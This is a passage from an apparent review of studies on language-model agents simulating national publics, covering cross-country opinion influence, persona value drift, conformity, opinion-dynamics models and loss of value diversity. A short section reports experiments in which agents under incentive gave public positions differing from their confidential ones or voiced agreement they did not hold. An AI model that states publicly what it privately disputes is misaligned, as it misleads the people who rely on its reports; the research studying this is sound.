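Here p is the share of posts shown to a country's agents that are domestic, and q is that country's share of all recommended posts. If 26% of all recommended posts came from Japan but 90% of those shown to Japanese agents did, the index would be 0.86. An index of 0 means that agents read domestic posts in proportion to their availability, and 1 means that they read only domestic posts. Japan had the highest index of the three countries from the beginning. In all three, agents read more and more domestic posts as the rounds went on.

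Japan's position near India was mostly an error in the starting point. The simulation put Japanese agents far on the optimistic side before they had any contact with foreigners. The survey percentages in Stokes, excluding people who didn't answer, give a real Japanese score of about 1.3 in 2014 and 1.2 in 2018. Japanese people were therefore no more optimistic than Americans about trade and wages in 2014, and less optimistic in 2018.

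The American agents stayed between 1.0 and 1.2. The researchers credit the use of several languages, which they think activates cultural attitudes that resist the usual drift toward consensus. But the Indian and American agents both wrote in English, so a difference in language can't explain why those two countries stayed apart. Isolation may also have contributed, since the American agents too came to read mostly domestic posts.

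Individual agents also swung widely, even though the average was stable. One American office manager gave "decrease" a probability of 57% in round 5, 29% in round 6, 41% in round 10 and 71% in round 11. His posts in rounds 6 and 11 hardly differ, and both call for fair trade policies that benefit everyone. Results also varied from run to run, with standard deviations of 0.10 for the United States, 0.13 for India and 0.17 for Japan. The American scores ranged over only 0.2, so three runs are too few to say much about small movements in them.

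### South Korea, Brazil and Peru

The change was much clearer in the second case, which used the same question. South Korea began at about 0.8 and ended at about 0.3, while Brazil and Peru ended at about 0.4. The standard deviation between runs was at most 0.024 for all three countries.

In round 1, posts by Brazilians and Peruvians made up 73.3% of what the South Koreans saw. These two groups were 72% of the agents, so the recommender was mixing countries almost as if it chose posts at random. The foreign share fell to 59.5% in round 2 and 3.5% by round 8, and after round 12 the South Koreans received no foreign posts. Most of their contact with foreigners therefore came in the first few rounds.

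The run without foreign posts rules out the possibility that the simulated South Koreans would have drifted to 0.3 anyway. A score of 0.3 requires an average probability of at least 70% for "increase", because every other answer scores at least 1. In the survey, 45% of South Koreans gave that answer in 2014 and 56% in 2018. Without foreign contact, the simulated South Koreans missed the survey by an average of only 0.039 across all rounds, which would be impossible if they had spent many rounds at 0.3. The foreign posts very probably caused the shift. They also made the study's most accurately simulated population less accurate.

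South Korea passed Brazil and Peru and ended up more favorable to trade than either, so "convergence" doesn't quite describe the result. In the simplest models of social influence, people move toward the average of the opinions they encounter, so an agent can't move past all of those opinions. The posts that reached South Korea may have been more enthusiastic about trade than the average Brazilian or Peruvian vote, or the South Koreans may have kept persuading one another after they were isolated.

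To show how opinions travel, the researchers trace individual posts. A Peruvian mechanic writes in round 1 that fairly managed trade can be good and that Peruvians can raise their wages if they prepare and adapt. A South Korean restaurant owner who received his post writes in round 2 that imported ingredients increased her sales and let her pay her staff better. Two of her South Korean readers then go from 71% to 82% confidence in the answer "increase". These chains illustrate how posts might change opinions, but they are poor evidence that posts do so, because the researchers looked specifically for cases in which readers had changed their answers. Before sharpening, the readers' change is a single step from 60% to 70%. The restaurant owner herself became slightly less confident that trade raises wages.

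It is also unclear whether the posts' foreign origin mattered. The South Koreans read many posts from abroad that favored trade. A run with equally favorable posts by South Korean authors would separate the effect of the argument from that of its origin.

The study's best evidence of cross-country influence comes from one population, one question and one backbone model. Results varied little between runs, which suggests that the same setup would give the same result again. This consistency is little evidence about other countries or questions, and the study includes only three combinations of country and question.

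### Dutch users and Dutch news in Zimbabwe

In the third case, 100 Zimbabwean agents considered whether a girl should honor her family's wishes "even if she does not want to marry". The options run from "strongly agree" (0) to "strongly disagree" (3), so a higher score means more support for the girl's own choice. Without intervention, the agents scored between about 1.5 and 1.7. The researchers then introduced Dutch influence by adding either 50 Dutch users who strongly disagreed with the statement or five Dutch news organizations with the same position.

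The news organizations moved the Zimbabweans noticeably further toward disagreement than the users did. Zhang and colleagues conclude that news media change norms more than ordinary people do.

Exposure differed too much to support that conclusion. Posts by Dutch users made up less than 2% of the Zimbabweans' recommendations, whereas the program guaranteed each agent at least one news post per round, or 20% of its recommendations. News therefore had at least ten times the exposure. The researchers say they built in this guarantee to imitate real platforms, and news probably would reach more people on a platform with such a rule. But the experiment doesn't show whether a news post persuades an agent more than a user's post does. A fairer test would guarantee every Zimbabwean one post by a Dutch user per round.

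Other runs suggest that the news didn't have to be Dutch. The researchers also gave each country a single news organization of its own, with no foreign contact, and measured the effect as

normalized effect = change in the promoted answer's share / (1 − its share before the news)

Dividing by the largest possible gain accounts for how little room a popular answer has to grow. In India, 75% already chose "increase", so a gain of 3.2 percentage points out of a possible 25 counts as 0.13. In Zimbabwe, a domestic organization that argued for "strongly disagree" had an effect of 0.51, the largest effect of negative news in any country, while one that argued for "strongly agree" had almost no effect.

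That asymmetry may reflect the model more than Zimbabwe. Ziaei found that models tend to give the socially desirable answer about violence against wives regardless of persona. If Maverick has a similar leaning on forced marriage, news that agrees with it would easily persuade agents, and news that opposes it would fail. The agents' posts are at least consistent with this, since even those who defend family tradition typically add that the girl's happiness matters just as much. Running the experiment in the other direction, with Zimbabwean news organizations and a Dutch audience, would help separate the two explanations.

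The Dutch agents kept their views throughout. The researchers attribute this to one-way influence, saying that the Dutch agents held firm despite sustained exposure to 100 Zimbabweans. But their own analysis of the recommendations found very little traffic between the two countries, and most of it went from the Netherlands to Zimbabwe, so the Dutch agents seldom read Zimbabwean arguments and can hardly have resisted them.

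### Simulated change and real change

Agents that closely match a survey at the start may still not change their minds as people would. The researchers say that opinions may converge faster in the simulation than in reality. To defend the speed of the South Korean shift, they cite a political scandal in 2016, when the president's approval rating fell to 5% within weeks. But that drop was a reaction to dramatic news about one politician, so it is weak evidence of how fast people revise their views on trade after reading strangers' posts.

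Pew's two surveys allow a rough check on the trade question. In South Korea, the share saying that trade increases wages rose by 11 points between 2014 and 2018, so real opinion moved in the same direction as in the simulation. In Brazil it fell by 12 points. The two countries went from almost level in 2014, at 45% and 44%, to 24 points apart in 2018, whereas in the simulation their scores converged. In the United States, which has the steadiest scores in the simulation, the share rose from 17% to 31%, one of the largest increases that Stokes reports.

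These figures don't refute the simulation, since few South Koreans were reading Brazilian posts about wages in those years, but they do show how much it leaves out. Pew Research Center found that people were more likely to say that trade raises wages in countries whose economies had recently grown faster. MAWM doesn't simulate an economy, and its agents see only one another's posts and, in some runs, the news.

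The researchers cite World Values Survey data showing that attitudes in Zimbabwe have changed over time. The share of respondents who agreed that men make better political leaders than women rose from 52% in 2001 to 58% in 2012, then fell to 45% in 2020. The share who disagreed that university matters more for boys than for girls rose from 81% to 86%. The researchers also report that countries with more internet access tend to have more gender equality, after accounting for income, urbanization, school enrollment and region. No survey has repeated the marriage question, so they claim to have confirmed only the direction of change and its cause, which they take to be exposure to information.

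The evidence for the direction of the shift is weak. The figures come from different questions, and agreement on political leaders rose for a decade before it fell. The simulation could also hardly have moved the other way, because the only outside voices in it argued for equality. The evidence for the cause is weaker still, because a correlation across countries between internet access and equality doesn't show that foreign news changed anyone's mind in Zimbabwe.

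### Whether the model remembers the surveys

The Pew and World Values Survey results are public, so a model may have read them during training. In that case, a small error would reflect the model's memory of the results and would be little evidence that the simulated people are realistic. The researchers reply that the program never gives the model any national totals. A hundred agents answer independently, and the program adds up their votes afterward.

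That reply would be stronger if each agent had to choose one option. In MAWM, an agent gives a probability for every option, so a model that has roughly memorized how South Koreans answered could give about the same national percentages a hundred times, and the average would look well calibrated. The agents' answers do vary somewhat, so they are not all repeating identical percentages. But in Wang's results for Europe, agents' answers varied a good deal while reflecting little about the agents beyond their country.

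The researchers also argue that a model with perfect recall would not make such different errors in English and in the national language. This is a fair argument against exact recall, but partial recall could easily depend on language, since a model may have read about a Thai survey mainly in Thai.

The researchers' best argument against memorization comes from the contact experiments. No survey contains the round-by-round effect of Brazilian posts on South Korean readers, so the model can't have memorized it. For the same reason, nobody can check that effect against human data. The researchers conclude that the only real test of the simulated changes would be to predict events that happen after the model's training ends, which they have not yet tried.

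## Whether agents keep their assigned values in conversation

An agent that argues out of character in its sixth conversation may have lost its assigned values through contact with other agents, or it may never have expressed them. In the second case, the problem is in the persona or the backbone model, and fewer conversations wouldn't help. The agents simulating Japanese people in Zhang and colleagues' trade discussions, for instance, were far too optimistic from the start.

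In a September 2026 study, Atif and colleagues measured separately how often agents failed to express their assigned values at the start and how often they drifted later. Fewer than half of the agents clearly expressed the values in their first two conversations, but only 2% to 6% drifted afterward.

### Six short conversations per agent

Atif and colleagues started with about 90,000 World Values Survey participants in 66 countries, dropped those with missing background facts or from thinly sampled areas, and drew about 1,200 of the rest at random. The sample covers eight cultural regions: the African-Islamic, Confucian and English-speaking countries, Latin America, West and South Asia, and Orthodox, Catholic and Protestant Europe. Each persona contains a biography of about 100 words and the person's ratings (high, medium or low) on the two dimensions of the cultural map, traditional to secular-rational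 and survival to self-expression.

Each persona also has a communication style. Persuasive agents try to win the other person over, and receptive agents consider opposing arguments without demanding immediate evidence. An agent can be one, both or neither. The researchers assigned the styles at random so that no culture would have a typical one.

The 15 topics suited the agents' occupations and included irrigation limits for farmers, the cost of university, automation in shops and the retirement age. Two agents from different cultural backgrounds discussed a claim in private. Before each message, an agent had to infer the other's values and decide whether to adapt its stance, maintain it or reject the other's argument. It also had to consider whether its own values should change. Each message could be at most 30 words long. The summary each agent carried into later conversations also recorded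 any shift in its stance or values.

The agents ran on GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Flash and the small open model Gemma-4-E4B. The dataset contains 3,895 conversations, and each agent took part in about six on average.

### Strict and lenient scoring

Another model, Gemini 3 Flash, judged what each agent said. It rated the agent twice, once on its first two conversations and once on its whole history. On each dimension it chose one of five labels. For the traditional versus secular-rational dimension, these were strongly traditional, leaning traditional, balanced, leaning secular-rational and strongly secular-rational.

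Under the strict rule, an agent given traditional values, for example, is faithful if the judge rates its first two conversations as strongly or leaning traditional. The lenient rule also accepts "balanced". An agent has drifted if its position over the whole history differs from its position in the first two conversations.

| Model | Faithful at the outset, strict | Faithful at the outset, lenient | Drifted, strict | Drifted, lenient |
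|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 44.2% | 52.5% | 1.9% | 0.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 44.6% | 47.5% | 3.9% | 1.0% |
| Gemma-4-E4B | 32.1% | 37.1% | 6.4% | 2.4% |

Counting "balanced" as faithful raises the faithfulness score by only 3 to 8 points, so few of the failures come from agents that were assigned a clear position but sounded neutral.

The drift figures count all personas, including those that never expressed their assigned values and so could not drift from them. If every persona that drifted was faithful at first, the share of faithful personas that drifted is 4% for GPT-4o, 9% for Gemini and 20% for Gemma. These are upper limits, though Gemma's is no longer small.

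### Moderate personas and persuasive styles

Atif and colleagues fitted a logistic regression for each model to find out which personas failed. Personas with a medium rating did worst. With Gemini, other things being equal, the odds of failure for a persona with survival values were 0.035 times the odds for one with a medium rating on that dimension. If the medium persona failed half the time, the survival persona would fail about 3% of the time. With GPT-4o, the ratio was 0.144, which would mean about 13%. The researchers explain the strict and lenient rules only for personas with a clear position, so it is unclear how much of this result depends on how they scored medium ones.

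A persuasive style multiplied the odds of failure by about 3.3 with Gemini and Gemma and by 5 with GPT-4o. These increases would raise a 50% failure rate to 77% and 83%, respectively. Because the researchers assigned the styles at random, the persuasive style very probably caused the extra failures. They suspect that an instruction to persuade makes a model produce generic arguments that reflect the persona less.

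Receptiveness may matter as much as persuasion. The persuasive category seems to consist of agents that were persuasive but not receptive. Agents that were neither persuasive nor receptive also failed more often with GPT-4o and Gemini. The study defines low receptiveness as demanding substantial evidence and logical consistency, and an agent that keeps asking for evidence could easily sound secular-rational regardless of its persona.

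The researchers then ran 82 personas with only the value ratings and no demographic details. Strict faithfulness was 71% for GPT-4o, 68% for Gemini and 39% for Gemma. The GPT-4o and Gemini scores are much higher than in the main results, which suggests that describing someone as a rural Indonesian farmer weakens the effect of assigning him secular values. But the comparison isn't quite fair, because the 82 personas covered all combinations of the two ratings evenly, while the main sample followed the survey. The two groups therefore contained different proportions of the medium profiles, which fail most. Rerunning the same 82 personas with their demographics would settle whether those details caused the difference. Gemma's 7-point gain and the slight rise in strict drift, which for GPT-4o amounts to three personas, are both within the margin of error for so small a group.

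### A population with a different shape

The individual failures didn't cancel out, so the overall mix of values was also wrong. The table compares the assigned profiles with the judge's final ratings for two of the nine combinations.

| Profile | Assigned | GPT-4o | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Gemma-4-E4B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medium on both dimensions | 19.8% | 13.0% | 7.7% | 6.6% |
| Traditional and survival | 10.3% | 18.4% | 37.2% | 39.2% |

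The most common shift was from traditional values with a medium rating on survival to traditional and survival values. It occurred in 13% of all personas with GPT-4o and 21% with each of the other two models.

Several rare profiles became more common with every model, including the one that combines secular-rational values with survival values. With Gemma, that profile grew from 2% to 18% of the personas even in the run without demographics. If agents were simply becoming more alike, the rare profiles should have shrunk too. The simulated population is therefore distorted in more than one direction, and measuring only the loss of diversity within the group could miss much of the problem.

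Atif and colleagues attribute the distortion to repeated interaction, but their drift figures point to an earlier cause. They compare each agent's assigned profile with its final rating, so the result includes any error present from the start. With GPT-4o, 13% of personas made the largest movement, not counting those that made smaller ones, while under 2% drifted after the first two conversations. Most of the distortion must therefore have been present by then. The researchers never questioned agents in the solo condition, so it is unknown whether the distortion existed before any conversation.

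The choice of topics could also explain the move toward survival values. That end of the scale emphasizes economic and physical security, and the agents were discussing crop prices, unemployment benefits and pensions. A real person with moderate values who worried about his harvest would probably sound survival-oriented too. Atif and colleagues suggest that the models themselves favor such framings. That would be surprising, because the same paper cites research in which language models lean toward Western, educated and liberal positions even when given a persona. The same judge could rate real survey participants discussing the same claims, which would help separate the two explanations.

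### Private answers before and after a debate

An older experiment asked agents for their opinions directly. In *Conformity, Confabulation, and Impersonation*, Baltaji, Hemmatian and Varshney (2024) gave GPT-3.5-Turbo national personas and questions on international relations from GlobalOpinionQA. Each agent first answered in private, and the researchers excluded those whose answers didn't fit the survey results for their country. The experiment therefore mostly tests whether agents keep an opinion they have already expressed.

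Groups of five then discussed the question. Agents in some groups were told to debate and defend their own perspectives, while those in other groups were told to collaborate. Afterward, each agent answered again in private. The table gives the share of agents whose private answer had changed.

| Agent's position before the discussion | Changed after debate | Changed after collaboration |
|---|---|---|
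| All five agree | 29% | 15% |
| One of four in the majority | 46% | 29% |
| Alone against the other four | 53% | 44% |
| All five differ | 81% | 67% |

Some agents voiced their teammates' opinion during the discussion and then returned to their own in private, which Baltaji and colleagues call conformity. Among lone dissenters who kept their private opinion through a debate, 43% of the opinions they voiced during the debate differed from it. But the figure was 71% in groups that had agreed from the start, where there was nobody to conform to, so pressure from others can't be the whole explanation. The researchers note that agents sometimes made mistakes when summarizing the replies, which may account for some of these mismatches.

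After debates, 15.59% of the agents' private opinions matched neither what the agent had said beforehand nor anything that anyone had argued, compared with 8.85% after collaboration. Agents also introduced themselves with a nationality that wasn't their own in 3.12% of debate messages and 0.26% of collaboration messages. In a published debate on whether Ukraine should join the European Union, the Spanish agent said it was speaking "as the French agent" and argued in favor. The Italian agent, the only one of the five to oppose membership at first, argued against it in the debate and then privately switched sides.

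A list of the other participants' nationalities was often enough to change the first speaker's opinion before any other agent had spoken. Baltaji and colleagues suggest that the nationalities are just more text in the language model's prompt, and that each makes the opinions associated with it more likely. This would also explain why the agents didn't follow the human pattern, in which a single ally greatly reduces the pressure to conform.

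Telling agents to defend their views made them less consistent, much as the persuasive style did in the newer study. GPT-3.5-Turbo is long out of date, so the percentages are weak evidence about current models.

Baltaji and colleagues also had no comparison with agents that answered twice without a discussion. *From Simulated Citizens to Simulated Deliberation* provides one for six models in use in 2026. In groups of six split evenly on Korean policy questions, 35% to 50% of the agents changed sides over three rounds of debate. When the researchers asked the question again without discussion, 16% of the main model's answers changed. In another version, each agent wrote its speeches without seeing anyone else's. In five of the six models, these groups ended in nearly the same place as groups that had a real exchange, so much of what looks like persuasion happens even when agents can't see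 each other's arguments.

### Why low drift is weak reassurance

These rates of change are far above the 2% to 6% that Atif and colleagues report, but they concern opinions on single questions. People's basic values change slowly, and Atif and colleagues point out that the low drift they found matches long-term studies of real people. However, some of this agreement comes from their prompt. Before every message, they told agents that "values are deeply ingrained and require time and repeated engagement" to change, so an agent that kept its values was following instructions.

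Every prompt also restated the agent's values. In the Korean experiments with the main model, adding one line that stated an agent's starting position, shown only in the first round, cut the share of agents that changed sides from about half to zero on nearly every question. *Prompting Against Persona Drift* (2026) reviews studies in which models lost their assigned role as a conversation grew, in one case within eight rounds. A proposed cause is that the original instruction has less influence as later text accumulates. Atif and colleagues' agents had short conversations and received their history as a brief summary, so little other text accumulated alongside the persona.

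The scoring also makes low measured drift more likely. The judge rated the first two conversations and the whole history in a single reply, and those two conversations make up about a third of the history on average. A model that has just described an agent as leaning traditional is likely to repeat the label unless something striking happened later.

Even real stability is useful only if the agents start from accurate positions. A model that ignored every persona and always argued from the same default position would have zero drift. The Korean researchers' example is a citizens' panel that met in 2017 to discuss two unfinished nuclear reactors. During the panel's three-day session, the share in favor of resuming construction barely moved, from 59.3% to 59.2%. Among agents built from participants' records, the share in favor before they had read anything was between 29% and 89%, depending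 on the model, while the real figure at that stage was 57%. If those agents had never changed their minds, they would have matched the panel's stability but badly misrepresented its opinion.

The failure at the outset is more serious for a researcher who wants to test, for example, how a news campaign affects people with traditional values. If half of the agents don't express the values in their profiles, the experiment measures the campaign's effect on a different population. Dropping the unfaithful agents, as Baltaji and colleagues did, would not fix this, because few agents with moderate values would remain.

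### How far a judge can read values from talk

These results assume that the judge's ratings are roughly right. To check this, Atif and colleagues had two human annotators from different cultural backgrounds rate 40 conversations. They measured agreement with Krippendorff's α, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. Gemini 3 Flash reached 0.41 with the humans. GPT-5.2, the other candidate judge, reached only 0.10, so the choice of judge could have changed the results considerably. Gemini agreed much better with one annotator (0.67) than with the other (0.35). The researchers therefore treat their percentages as approximate and rely on the contrast between frequent early failure and rare drift.

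Judge error could produce this contrast. Suppose every agent expressed its values perfectly and the judge got each dimension right 67% of the time. If an agent has to match on both dimensions to pass, and errors on the two dimensions are independent, only 45% of agents would pass, about the same as for GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash. If the judge misread an agent the same way both times, it would find no drift.

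The early failure is probably real despite this kind of error, though its size is uncertain. The same judge found 71% of GPT-4o's agents faithful when their personas contained only values, so it can recognize an assigned profile fairly often. It also rated Gemma's agents as less faithful than the other models' agents on the same topics.

The judge had little evidence to work from, because an average conversation had about ten messages and an agent's first two conversations came to roughly 300 words at most. A discussion of automation in shops also offers few occasions to mention God, abortion or national pride, which help to define the traditional end of the scale. The agents could answer "unknown" when they inferred each other's values, but the judge had to choose a label, so "balanced" had to cover both moderate values and a lack of evidence. *Value Faces* (2026) avoids this problem with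 a prompt that lets the model record "no data" for any value that a conversation doesn't touch on.

Models have trouble with this even when they have far more text. In *AI and My Values*, Yun, Su and Wang (2026) had a model fill in a values questionnaire for 20 people from a month of their messages to a chatbot, then compared its answers with theirs. On a six-point scale, 30% of the answers matched exactly and 64% were within one point. The model did worse on tradition and the security of society, the subjects closest to Atif and colleagues' two dimensions. On these, 54% of its answers were within one point, while random guessing would get up to 50%. One man rated the importance of a secure and stable country 5 out of 6, but the model gave it a 2 because he had never brought it up.

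Narrower questions seem to improve agreement. The judge in *Pseudo-Deliberation in Language Models* (2026) first identifies which values are present in a text, then whether the text endorses or discourages each one. Its agreement with human annotators reached a κ of about 0.62 (κ, like α, corrects for chance agreement), while two humans reached 0.75 on the first step and 0.81 on the second. These figures can't be compared directly with the α of 0.41 because the texts and the list of values were different.

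Even a better judge would see only what agents say to each other, which can differ from what they say in private. In *What LLM Agents Say When No One Is Watching*, Ghaffarizadeh, Izadkhah and colleagues (2026) put pairs of agents in situations such as a promotion decision and asked each agent for a public and a confidential position at every turn. In some runs, one agent had something to gain from agreeing publicly or something to lose from disagreeing. That agent's public and confidential positions differed roughly 40% of the time, compared with about 3% without such pressure. The models ranged from about 9% for Claude Opus 4.6 to over 90% for Gemini 3.1 Pro.

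In *Everyone Conforms, No One Believes*, YS (2026) told most agents in a group that they privately opposed a norm, and 64% to 94% of these agents failed to oppose it in the discussion. The prompt also said that they wanted to fit in and that everyone else agreed. Without those two statements, the range was still 52% to 92%. *Believed but Not Said* (2026) reports the opposite pattern, with agents adopting a falsehood in their private answers but rarely endorsing it in public.

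Atif and colleagues' agents had less reason to hide anything, since they were chatting one to one with no job at stake. Still, an agent that sounds survival-oriented when discussing crop prices might give the expected answers if asked the ten survey questions directly. Asking those questions before the first conversation and after the last would show whether the agent failed to adopt its values or just didn't bring them up.

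## How contact between agents reduces their differences

Many simulated publics start with too little variety, partly because post-training pushes agents toward the same answers, and contact between agents usually reduces that variety further. Since agents can also drift without discussion, the most informative studies run the same agents with and without it.

### What simple models of opinion predict

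Mathematical models of opinion are much older than language models. In the one that Morris DeGroot published in 1974, people repeatedly replace their opinion with a weighted average of the opinions around them, including their own:

new opinion of person k = Σ a(j, k) × old opinion of person j, summed over all j

Here a(j, k) is the weight that person k gives to person j, and each person's weights add up to 1.

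Suppose Ana, Ben and Carla rate their support for a trade deal at 0, 40 and 100. In each round, they update their ratings, giving half the weight to their own opinion and a quarter to each of the others. After one round they are at 35, 45 and 60, and after two rounds at about 44, 46 and 50. They end up at 46.7, the average of their starting opinions. If Carla instead keeps 80% of the weight for her own opinion and gives the others 10% each, the group settles at 64.4. Stubborn or well-connected people pull the compromise toward their own starting opinions.

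*Bayesian Belief Layer for Controllable Opinion Dynamics in LLM Agents* (2026) contrasts this with bounded confidence, a model in which people ignore opinions too far from their own. Suppose the three friends listen only to people within 50 points of themselves and weight everyone they listen to equally. Ana and Ben are 40 points apart, so they meet at 20. Carla is 60 points from Ben, so she listens to nobody and stays at 100. The group now has two clusters that will never merge. With a limit of 70 points, all three would end up at about 46.

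In both models, no agent's opinion can move outside the range of the starting opinions. Averaging with equal influence also keeps the group's mean opinion neutral if the starting opinions are evenly balanced around neutral.

In *Opinion Consensus Formation Among Networked Large Language Models*, Yazici, Kayaalp and colleagues (2026) tested the averaging model on groups of 20 agents running on Gemini 2.0 Flash. The agents started out in favor of, neutral on or against topics such as bitcoin, veganism and remote work, then exchanged messages with their neighbors in a network for 80 rounds. The prompts specified how much weight each agent should give its own previous opinion. Another model scored each message, and the researchers converted the scores to a scale from 0 to 1.

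The agents converged at about the speed that the model predicts. In DeGroot's model, disagreement halves every

t = ln 2 / (−ln |λ₂|)

rounds, where λ₂ (the second-largest eigenvalue of the table of weights) is roughly the share of disagreement that survives each round. For Ana, Ben and Carla with equal weights, it is 0.25. The halving times of the agents' disagreement closely followed this curve, and by the end the standard deviation of their opinions averaged only 0.083.

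Given the starting opinions and the network, the averaging model correctly predicted a group's final opinion (for, neutral or against) 32% of the time, which is no better than guessing. Discussions leaned negative on bitcoin and positive on veganism. Groups that started mostly in favor of bitcoin could still turn against it, while groups that started against it tended to stay against it.

Other studies have similar results. In *Characterizing Opinion Evolution of Networked LLMs* (2026), adding a term for the model's own bias on the topic improved predictions of agents' opinions more than any other addition. Llama 3.1 agents followed this bias almost exclusively, while Qwen3 agents gave the most weight to their neighbors' opinions. *Hidden Anchors in Multi-Agent LLM Deliberation* (2026) describes models whose agents move outside the range of the starting opinions, which can't happen if agents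 only average each other's opinions. The simulated South Koreans who became more favorable to trade than either foreign group may be another example. A consensus among agents therefore may not reflect the opinions they started with.

### Value diversity in groups of simulated countries

*Beyond Alignment* tests the effects of contact between agents that represent different countries. Each agent received a two-sentence prompt with the name of a country and an instruction to give answers typical of that country's culture, then answered 223 World Values Survey questions. The main tests used 18 backbone models and five agents, one each for Brazil, China, Mexico, Nigeria and New Zealand. Further tests drew on 19 countries.

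The researchers define the value diversity of two agents as the distance between their answers, as a percentage of the largest possible distance:

D(x, y) = 100 × √[ Σ (xₖ − yₖ)² ] / √[ Σ Δₖ² ]

Here xₖ and yₖ are the two agents' answers to question k, and Δₖ is the number of steps from the first option to the last. If one agent answers three four-option questions with 1, 2, 4 and the other answers 1, 4, 3, the squared differences add up to 5 out of a possible 27, and the score is 43. A group's score is the average over all pairs of agents.

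The researchers calculated a human reference score of 44.07 from each country's most common answer to each question. Every group of five agents that shared one backbone model scored lower. The Gemini 2.5 Pro group came closest at 36.12, and the Qwen2.5-32B group scored lowest at 20.44. Newer models did not reliably score higher. For example, GPT-5.4 scored 25.06, while the older GPT-5-mini scored 31.43.

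Even this diversity was partly noise, since groups of five agents that were all supposed to be Chinese still scored between 4.6 and 15.2, depending on the model.

The human reference is also flawed, because a country's most common answer can hide how similar populations are. If 51% of Brazilians agree with a statement and 49% of Mexicans do, their most common answers are opposites even though the two publics answered almost identically. The score of 44.07 may therefore exaggerate how far apart the countries are. This could help explain why Chae and colleagues, who compared whole answer distributions, found exaggerated differences with a similar prompt.

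Diversity was only weakly correlated with accuracy (−0.12 across the 18 models), which the researchers measured as closeness to the country's most common answers. With so few models, the true correlation could plausibly lie anywhere between −0.56 and 0.37, so a moderate relationship in either direction remains possible. Accuracy and diversity did not always go together in individual models. Grok 3's agents were fairly accurate but too similar to one another, while Gemini 2.5 Pro's were more varied but less accurate.

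Giving the agents different backbone models helped a little. The researchers scored all 1.89 million ways of assigning the 18 models to the five countries. The most diverse combination beat the best single model by 1.65 points but was still more than 6 points short of the human score. Another combination gained 3.18 points of diversity and 1.21 of accuracy over a comparable single model. Some of the gain is probably luck, because the researchers picked the best results from a very large number, using the same answers that produced the scores.

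Choosing other countries didn't close the gap either. With three recent models, the researchers tried every set of five from the 19 countries, and the best sets scored between 29.2 and 35.5. As they added more countries, the groups fell further behind the human reference.

### One look at the other agents' answers

All these scores come from the solo condition. To test the effect of contact, the researchers asked the agents the same questions again, this time showing each one the other four agents' previous answers, labeled by culture. An agent could consider these answers but didn't have to.

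When agents met outsiders, groups on all the backbone models in this test lost diversity, by 1.27 points on average. Social identity theory, from psychology, suggests that contact can have the opposite effect on people, strengthening their attachment to their own group and sharpening the differences between groups. Over five rounds, many of the agent groups continued to lose diversity, some, such as the one running on Claude Opus 4.7, stayed at the new level, and none returned to its starting level. Accuracy mostly rose slightly after the first round and then showed no clear trend.

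The loss of 1.27 points is small, between 4% and 6% of the starting scores. Even the best model was about 8 points below the human reference before any contact, so in this experiment most of the shortfall in diversity was there from the start. But the contact was very limited, since agents saw only the number of the chosen option, with no argument for it.

The researchers also tested whether diversity affects group decisions, using participatory budgeting, in which citizens vote on how to spend public money. They compared two groups of five agents, one representing the five countries with the lowest diversity score and the other the five with the highest. Each agent chose 4 of 13 public projects, such as a green energy program or a network of safety cameras, and the vote was repeated 20 times. The low-diversity group concentrated its votes on a few projects, while the high-diversity group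 spread them more widely. The pattern was similar on all three backbone models tested.

However, the two groups contained different countries. People in the first five countries may have had more similar priorities for public spending, in which case a perfect simulation would show the same pattern. The researchers acknowledge this and call the result descriptive. The agents also voted separately, so the budgeting test did not measure the effect of contact.

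### The same agents alone and in a group

In *Redundancy Is Not Independence*, Fadel, Fahs and colleagues (2026) had agents read one another's arguments and paired every discussion with a run in which the same agents worked alone. Each group had 25 agents with roles such as nurse, accountant or factory worker. They discussed abortion, climate policy, immigration or whether politics should move to the left.

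Each persona also included a starting position on a seven-point scale from strongly against (−1) to strongly for (+1). Twelve agents started on each side and one was neutral. Thirteen of the 25 were "firm", meaning their prompts told them to favor information that supported their beliefs.

In each of ten rounds, an agent wrote two or three sentences of reasoning. From the second round on, it first saw its own previous text and, in the group runs, its neighbors' texts. A separate model then read each agent's position from its text. The researchers ran every combination of three small open models (Llama 3.1 8B, Mistral 7B and Qwen2.5 7B), four topics and three random seeds. Each combination had one solo run and three group runs, one on each of three networks:

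| Condition | Neighbors per agent | Average variance in round 10 | Average loss since round 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alone | 0 | 0.324 | 44% |
| Ring with a few shortcuts | 6 | 0.165 | 70% |
| Two communities with few links between them | 6 to 7 | 0.097 | 82% |
| Everyone reads everyone | 24 | 0.075 | 86% |

Variance here measures how widely the positions are spread. It is 0 if all agents agree and 1 if half are at each extreme. The average variance in round 1 was 0.573.

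The agents' variance fell by 44% without any contact between them. All of the drop occurred between the first two rounds, after which the average stayed level. The researchers suspect that their prompt caused some of it, because only the first-round prompt included an instruction to match the strength of the wording to the agent's position.

Groups ended with less variance than the same agents alone in 98 of 108 comparisons. The agents' own statements of their position gave the same count. (The model that read the positions agreed reasonably well with a human annotator, but it tended to judge texts as slightly too extreme.)

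Fadel and colleagues note that 62% to 69% of the groups' total fall in variance had occurred by the second round. They sensibly recommend collecting agents' judgments before the agents read one another, but most of that early fall was not due to contact. By their figures, the groups' variance in round 2 was roughly 0.25 to 0.29, compared with 0.315 for the solo agents. Most of the additional loss from contact built up over the following eight rounds.

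The direction of the loss is harder to explain with the classical models. A balanced group of agents that average their opinions would drift to neutral, but in 53 of the 108 group runs, every agent that still held a position ended on the same side. In 21 of these, all 25 agents reached the same extreme. The average distance from neutral rose from 0.70 to 0.78 in the groups, while among solo agents it fell to 0.60. Of the other 55 group runs, 36 had a smaller side that lost at least half its members, only nine kept a substantial minority while losing more variance than the solo run, and 10 lost no more variance than the solo agents.

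Models' output may narrow even without discussion. Kong, Lai and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-LLM Systems Exhibit Robust Semantic Collapse*, let three agents talk without a set topic for up to 1,000 rounds. The agents' vocabulary kept growing, but the meaning of their messages stayed close to where it began. Human discussions on Reddit, matched for topic and length, ranged more widely. The output of a single model that repeatedly read its own earlier text narrowed in much the same way as the agents' messages. Kong and colleagues suspect that text already in the prompt makes similar text more likely, which then makes the next text more similar still. Because they measured the meaning of texts and not opinions, this feedback is only a possible explanation for the solo agents' drift.

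### Three prompts that delay the loss

Fadel and colleagues also tried three ways of keeping the groups diverse, including Private Anchor and Role-Grounding Reasoning. In Private Anchor, each agent writes a private reply before its public one and is prompted to rely on its own view, especially when several neighbors seem to be following the crowd. In Role-Grounding Reasoning, each agent has to start from an observation about its own job and is told that the number of people who agree is never a reason.

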